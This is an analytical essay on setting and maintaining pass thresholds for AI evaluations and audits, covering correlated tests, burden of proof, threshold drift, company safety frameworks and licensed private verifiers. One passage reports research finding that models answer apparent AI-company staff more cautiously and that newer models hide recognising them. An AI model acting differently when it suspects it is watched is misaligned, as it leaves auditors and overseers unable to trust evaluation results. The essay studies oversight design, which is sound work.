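Regulators and developers often require a model to pass every test in a set. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) analyzes this rule when there are 100 flawed models for every good one, and each test wrongly passes a flawed model 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time. If the tests err independently, a model that passes eight out of eight is 99% likely to be good, but the rule rejects a third of the good models. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 also makes a passing model 99% likely to be good, and it accepts nearly all the good models.

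The number of tests needed rises quickly if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5 between the tests' underlying scores, a rule that requires passing every test needs 5,182 tests to reach 99% and rejects more than nine in ten good models. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team applies 12 tests to 500 versions of a model, assumes a correlation of 0.2, and expects to release 0.4 flawed versions. If the correlation is actually 0.4, it should expect to release 4.3.

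These results are calculated from assumed error rates rather than measured on real tests, and few regulators will face 100 flawed models for every good one. The advice to measure how correlated the tests' errors are is still sound. Pollanen also restricts the lenient rule to tests of a single requirement, so a pass in cybersecurity can't offset a fail in biology.

### What a pass says about use

A statistical guarantee applies only to items like those in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the agency's 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that set. An auditor's certificate should therefore state which accuracy it covers.

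Even the wider universe of test items may not resemble real use. Suppose a system is right on 95% of routine requests and 70% of unusual ones. If 80% of the test items are routine, its true rate on the test is 90%. If half the requests in actual use are unusual, it is right only 82.5% of the time. Adding more items in the same mix would only measure the 90% more precisely. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of conditions in which a system will operate, so a regulator may need to reweight them or commission new ones.

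Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests, so a clean result can't be quoted as the rate of harm that ordinary users will see. This difference is weak grounds for criticising the benchmarks, since their designers wanted the prompts to resemble attacks rather than ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

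A low score on a test of a dangerous ability doesn't establish the most the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. Testing a thousand more items under the original conditions would have made the 5% estimate more precise without revealing the higher rates. A pass on such a test therefore becomes weaker evidence as people find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

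### Weighing the two errors

A 5% limit on false passes is a convention. A regulator could instead start from how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. Suppose that half the systems submitted have a true rate of 90% and half have 85%. If a false pass is k times as harmful as a false fail, the regulator minimises expected harm by passing only scores that are at least k times as probable under the 90% rate as under the 85% rate.

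| Cost of a false pass relative to a false fail | Best mark out of 100 | False passes at 85% | False fails at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 times | 93 | 1.2% | 79% |
| 100 times | 98 | 0.002% | 99.8% |

At a ratio of 100, the test is too short to be useful because it would reject nearly every good system. With 1,000 items and a mark of 887, false passes stay below 0.1% and false fails drop to about 8%. When a false pass would be very harmful, the regulator should therefore lengthen the test as well as raise the mark.

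The best pass mark also depends on what share of the submitted systems are good. If nine out of ten are good, the mark for a ratio of 100 falls from 98 to 93. A regulator might therefore be tempted to relax the rule for developers with a good record, but a developer with a new kind of model has no relevant record.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to tests without failures. Suppose that a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail, and that the regulator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be a certain value or half that value. If the higher rate is 1%, the model must answer 915 prompts without giving a harmful answer before the regulator should pass it. At 0.1% the number is 9,204, and at 0.01% it is 92,097.

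The cost ratio has to come from a judgement about the actual consequences of each kind of error. Failing a capability check may mean only that the developer must add safeguards, in which case a false fail does fairly little harm. It does much more harm when it delays a driverless car that would have prevented deaths. The ratio, like the threshold, should be settled before anyone sees the scores.

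### Who has to prove what

For the same test and required level, the pass mark can vary widely depending on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law requires a true rate of at least 90%. If the developer has to show this with 95% confidence, the system must score at least 96 out of 100. If the regulator has to show with 95% confidence that the system falls short, a score of 85 is enough to pass. Under the first rule, a system with a true rate of 95% would fail more than half the time. Under the second, a system with a true rate of 85% would pass 57% of the time.

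Laws often leave the decision rule open. The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) raises the questions of how much of the range of uncertainty should lie above the threshold and whether every relevant group of people should get that level of performance. Feng and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer by presuming that a model fails too often until the evidence shows otherwise.

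For severe harms, it seems right that the developer should bear the burden of proof, mainly because of how each rule affects the developer's incentives over test length. If the regulator bears the burden, cutting the test from 100 items to 30 raises the chance that a system with a true success rate of 85% passes from 57% to 85%, so a developer gains by allowing less time or access. If the developer bears it, the same cut lowers the chance for a system with a 95% success rate from 44% to 21%, so a developer with a good system has a reason to pay for a longer test. The developer also controls access to the model and usually knows more about it.

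The strongest objection to a strict burden of proof is that no developer can run enough tests to prove that a catastrophe has less than a one-in-a-million chance per use. Requiring such proof by testing alone would keep every capable model off the market. A regulator could let the developer meet part of the burden with other evidence, such as limits on who can use the model or safeguards that auditors have separately tried to break. A small company may also be unable to afford thousands of expert-graded items, but a public body could maintain a shared set.

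Where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, the burden of proof can reasonably fall on the regulator. For example, users annoyed by an inaccurate meeting summariser can switch to another. The US laboratory scheme also tends to put the burden on the regulator, since a laboratory that gets a fifth of its samples wrong will probably avoid sanctions for a year. That leniency is easier to defend for a laboratory that patients already depend on than for an AI system that nobody uses yet.

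## Keeping the threshold meaningful as models and auditors change

A pass threshold can become lenient even if nobody changes it. A threshold based on comparison with other models moves when those models change. A fixed score stays the same while models get better at the test, attackers find new methods and more people rely on the system. Most of the limits for US laboratories stayed the same for 30 years, but a threshold for AI could be out of date within months.

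### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator accepts any new model whose risk is at most 10% higher than that of the last model it accepted. After *n* releases, the risk can reach 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times the original, even though each release follows the rule and looks like a small change. The rise can be 61% after five releases and about 160% after ten.

Risk rises faster if developers may compare their models with each other's. For example, a rule might allow each new model to be up to 10% riskier than its reference. If five companies release one model each in turn, and each uses the riskiest accepted model on the market as its reference, the fifth model can be 61% riskier than the original. If every company had to use the original as its reference, none of the five models could be more than 10% riskier than it.

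Each step may also be too small to detect, as in a chain of medical devices. On a benchmark of 200 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 percentage points. That can easily hide a gain of three points, but it would rarely hide the 15 points that five such gains add up to. A regulator can therefore limit the drift by comparing each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor. For example, a rule might allow a model to be at most 10% riskier than the last one accepted and at most 20% riskier than the original. Two successive increases of 10% would then fail at the second release, which would be 21% riskier than the original.

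### Similarly safe models in the EU code

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to arise, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. It may disregard minor increases in capability if they don't materially increase the risk.

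A model with this status doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to it after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the status can also exempt the developer from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report. The people most likely to notice a slow increase in risk would therefore have less access to these models and less information about them.

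The exemption lets qualified evaluators, who are scarce, spend their time on models that can do something new. A developer that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has just assessed would learn little from repeating the full assessment.

The code also limits drift by requiring the developer to know the reference model thoroughly. It assumes developers know their own models this well, but for anyone else's model, the developer needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. This rules out most comparisons with competitors' closed models, and therefore the chain of five companies. The reference must also have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. If a model that used the exemption can't serve as a reference, every comparison is with a fully assessed model, and increases can't accumulate. But the exemption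 from external evaluation is itself part of the assessment rules, so a developer could argue that an exempt model has completed the assessment too. The EU's AI Office could settle this by accepting only references that had an external evaluation.

Models on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references without the full assessment, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This exemption resembles the treatment of medical devices sold before 1976. It probably matters less for AI, because few leading models will score as low as one from early 2025. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Six months is a long time for a widely used model to stay on the market without a valid comparison.

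Another clause of the code exempts a developer from protecting a model against theft if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable. This is sound because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the UK AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models are only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, so a model could lose its protection within a year while being as dangerous as before. The same reasoning would be a poor basis for dropping other safeguards, such as a filter on harmful requests, because many people who would misuse a product they already have wouldn't install another.

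Comparison with peers can also make a requirement stricter. Samwald and colleagues ask for evaluations, risk modelling and elicitation that are at least "state-of-the-art". If one company finds a better way to bring out a model's abilities, the others have to catch up, much as American factories have to match the cleanest 12%. Peer comparison therefore suits requirements about effort. A fixed reference is safer for limits on risk, because a worse competitor would otherwise lower the standard.

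### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on the most severe risks, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

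The argument for this clause is that attackers can choose the least protected model. If a competitor's model already gives detailed help to anyone who asks, a strict filter at OpenAI may frustrate biologists while stopping few attackers. A company that kept the filter anyway might lose customers to the less careful competitor, which could leave the public worse protected. If a company does loosen its filter, it is also better to announce the change than to make it quietly.

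How much harm relaxing the safeguards would do depends on how many attackers would otherwise use the competitor's model. Suppose 100 people would misuse OpenAI's model if its safeguards allowed it. If 90 of them would otherwise use the competitor's, relaxing the safeguards adds at most 10 attackers. If only 40 would, it adds as many as 60. Nobody has good figures for this, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards makes the estimate.

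The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor still allows a large drop in protection. If the competitor's filter stops 60% of attacks, one that stops 61% meets the requirement, even if OpenAI previously required 95%. Two companies that both follow this rule can't lower each other's standards, since neither may go below the other, but a third company that follows no such rule can still set the level for both. OpenAI also judges the next increase in risk against a baseline that includes the competitor's release, so a series of increases that each seem small can add up, as they do under the 10% rule.

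Under a less prominent clause that may matter more, OpenAI also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to disclose how much this affected its decision. An auditor could ask OpenAI for its decision both with and without considering other companies' models. The public should know if the safeguards are sufficient only when OpenAI takes those models into account.

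OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet EU and Californian law, uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's careless release can't raise the baseline. Anthropic, by contrast, questioned the literal wording of its upper biological threshold partly because many models already gave the help it described. But nearly every capable model will soon exceed a fixed baseline like OpenAI's. Exceeding it will still show that safeguards are necessary, but OpenAI will need the higher tier to identify the more dangerous models.

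Anthropic's policy depends on competitors in a different way. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If two companies were level and both followed this rule, neither would pause, however dangerous their models had become.

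The case for the condition is that a pause by one of several equal companies would barely delay the danger and might leave the frontier to less careful developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a poor bargain if Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. His objection applies to any ranking of companies, because even the best company may fall short of what safety requires.

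Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. This is some evidence that the company doesn't treat its competitors' pace as an excuse not to slow down. But the reported rule would not have required a company without a significant lead to delay, so an auditor checking compliance would have had to pass such a company whether or not it waited.

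The case for all these clauses is much weaker if the law binds every competitor. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for such a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, so that careful companies don't suffer commercially.

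OpenAI's limits would rise as confidence in safety measures increases. But confidence may grow simply through familiarity, so such a limit can drift too unless someone states in advance which evidence would justify raising it. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, a limit that would never rise. A national law of either kind would not bind competitors abroad, so the argument for competitor clauses would still apply to them.

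### Scores that go out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By July the best score was 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard testing software the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. The benchmark doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but a test that does could go out of date just as fast.

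Suppose a regulator had chosen such a test as a capability check in March and passed models that scored 20% or less. Every model would have passed in March, and the best would have failed by July. If the harm becomes possible at a score of about 20%, those fails are correct, and the regulator should keep the threshold even if every leading model now fails. The test is still useful for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, although developers will argue that a test everyone fails has become useless. The regulator will need a harder test to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

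Passes also go out of date. Astra scored 62.7% with one set of testing software and 99.9% on the same day with another, which used features designed by OpenAI. A model that scores 15% with today's software may therefore exceed 20% next year without any change to the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users might achieve, so a pass on a capability check should expire after a set period, or when better testing software appears.

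A safeguard test tends to become easier to pass over time. Developers study the attacks in the test and train their filters against them, while real attackers invent new ones. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attacks in an old test but only 70% of newer ones. If half of real attacks are new, the filter stops 84.5% of real attacks overall, yet it passes an audit that requires 95% on the old test. The regulator can keep the 95% threshold and replace the attacks in the test. Running the old and new attacks on the same filter once helps auditors avoid mistaking a harder test for a worse filter.

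Developers have every reason to object when a capability check goes out of date and most models fail it, but no reason to mention an outdated safeguard check that most filters pass. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore hear mainly about thresholds that developers want to relax, and it has to look for the lenient ones itself.

Even a threshold based on need can become too lenient as use grows. If people make 120 attempts a day to get forbidden advice from a chatbot, a filter that stops 99.2% of them lets through about one a day. If use of the chatbot grows tenfold and the attempts grow with it, the same filter lets through about ten a day. To keep to one, it would have to stop more than 99.9%. The regulator should record the level of use it assumed, so that everyone can see when the threshold needs to change.

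Models may also become better at recognising auditors. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Some older models mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. If auditors get more cautious answers than the public does, a filter or a model's refusals will look better in an audit than in use.

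Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, cautions that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could use both tests and samples of ordinary use, and demand a larger safety margin whenever the results differ.

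### The dispute over private auditors

The main disagreement over who should apply the threshold is whether competing private companies should do it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants the government to set safety standards and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the government's standards could lose its licence. California's SB 813 provides for similar verifiers.

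Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers competing for developers' business will compete on speed and cost. He points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were penalized about a decade later, but never heavily enough to threaten any agency's survival. An agency that had been strict from the start would have lost its share of a booming market.

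How well the comparison fits depends on how much the government's standard leaves to the verifier. If the standard requires a filter to stop 99% of attacks from a secret set that the government supplies, the cheapest honest verifier will reach the same verdict as the most expensive one. But a verifier can pass nearly anything if the standard requires "adequate" robustness. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls for shared baselines that are "floors, not ceilings", but describes them as the minimum that an evaluation must address. A minimum list of topics wouldn't specify how well a system has to do on each.

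At present, the client often helps set the pass threshold. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she works with clients to define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". That makes sense for a company testing its own product, but a pass under such a definition wouldn't give anyone else much assurance.

Even a precise standard can't rule out weak elicitation in a capability check, so a cheap, fast audit would also be the most likely to pass the model. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities.

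The defenders' main protection against leniency is the threat to a verifier's licence, which works only if someone notices that the verifier is too lenient. If ten models it wrongly passed are in use, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a visible disaster, the verifier has about a 90% chance of going one year without a disaster and a 60% chance of going five. The government could find out sooner by giving verifiers proficiency tests, and could suspend those that miss too many planted abilities.

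Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers impose penalties on developers. As Scholl notes, Fathom's version lacks this power, so a verifier's only real sanction is to refuse the certificate, which may lose it the client. Penalties would help a verifier deal with a developer that breaks its promises, but a developer that can change verifiers may choose one that rarely imposes them.

Fathom's other safeguards are accreditation, independence rules and professional liability. It concedes that AI assurance does not yet have independence rules like those in financial auditing, and that questions of liability are almost entirely unresolved. These safeguards could exclude incompetent verifiers and obvious conflicts of interest, but a competent verifier with no shares in the developer could still want the developer's business next year.

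If a regulator assigned verifiers at random, they would gain no business by being lenient. Suppose three verifiers wrongly pass 5%, 10% and 30% of unsafe models. If developers choose, those with unsafe models will prefer the third, and the risk of a wrong pass approaches 30%. Under random assignment, it averages 15%. Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the competition that was supposed to improve the science of testing. This is a fair criticism of a pure lottery, but the regulator could give more assignments to verifiers that find more planted abilities, so that they compete on detection.

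Scholl's article does not propose a replacement for licensed verifiers. Government testers would not compete for clients, but a government can be lenient too. The US laboratory regulator had no customers to lose, yet it chose limits that nearly every laboratory already met because it feared closing too many. Amodei's proposal would allow government agencies or authorised private bodies to test models. A regulator that used both could have government testers repeat a sample of the private audits.

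### Rules for revising the threshold

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Staff time | Models can change greatly between reviews, and a review may simply confirm the old number |
| Triggers for an early revision | Monitoring of incidents and new methods | Someone has to notice the trigger and admit that it has occurred |
| Tightening in announced steps | Investment by developers before each step | Governments can postpone the steps |
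| Publishing margins as well as verdicts | Some loss of commercial secrecy | Readers may make too much of small differences |
| A fixed floor based on harm | Research into consequences | The evidence may be thin or may change |
| Auditors assigned and paid independently | A levy or public money | There are few qualified auditors, and personal ties remain |

Setting review dates is the easiest way to keep a threshold meaningful. The EU code requires developers to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, which is slow for AI. A regulator that set a threshold on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, with an annual review, would have seen the best score rise from 0.5% to 62.7% before the first review was due.

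The code therefore requires developers to reassess sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the risks are unacceptable, or if their safeguards become materially less effective. Each new version of the framework they give the AI Office must also include a record of what changed and why. The developer decides whether a reassessment has been triggered, which is a weakness. It helps that the developer's report on each model must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If the developer wrote, for example, that the argument fails once public software raises the model's score above 20%, an outsider could check whether that had happened.

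OpenAI's experience shows why a promise to revise needs a deadline. In April 2025 the company expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI had paused some work in the meantime, so the late revision didn't mean it ignored the danger. A firmer rule would have barred further training of any model near the Critical level until the new version was ready.

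Raising the threshold in steps announced in advance gives developers time to plan and improve. A regulator could require filters to stop 95% of attacks in the first year, 97% in the second and 99% in the third, which would cut the number getting through from five in 100 to one. The US laboratory regulator gave two years' notice of its new limits for a similar reason, but tightened them only once. A regulator with a published schedule doesn't have to argue for a higher threshold each year, but it does have to resist requests for delay, and attackers may improve faster than it expected.

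Publishing margins takes little extra work, because the auditor already has the figures. Two filters that stop 95.2% and 99.4% of attacks both pass a 95% threshold, but the first lets through eight times as many. Margins can also give early warning. If three successive models score 12%, 16% and 19% on a capability check with a limit of 20%, a list of verdicts shows only three passes, but the rising scores suggest that the next model may fail. The EU code requires developers to report their safety margins to the AI Office, and a regulator could publish them where doing so wouldn't help attackers. Each figure needs its range of uncertainty, or buyers will treat a difference of half a point as meaningful.

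Of these remedies, only a floor based on harm directly limits how far a threshold can drift from what is needed. It resembles the second step of the US Clean Air Act, the review of remaining risk. It also requires the most research, and a floor based on a poor estimate may be wrong for years, so the regulator should be able to change the floor when the evidence about harm changes. High failure rates and careless competitors are not evidence about harm, although they may be reasons to give developers more time.

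Assigning assessors independently requires funding. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that the leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. They estimate that each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large US companies pay for a financial audit.

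The fund would end the direct payments that Scholl worries about, but if contributions were voluntary, companies could still influence it by threatening to stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Assessors may also be lenient because they hold shares in AI companies from earlier jobs or hope to work for one later. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the companies, where they would see more, but Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators reduces this risk, but some knowledge is lost because each new team has to learn how the company works. Only a handful of teams can do the work, so the same people may soon return.
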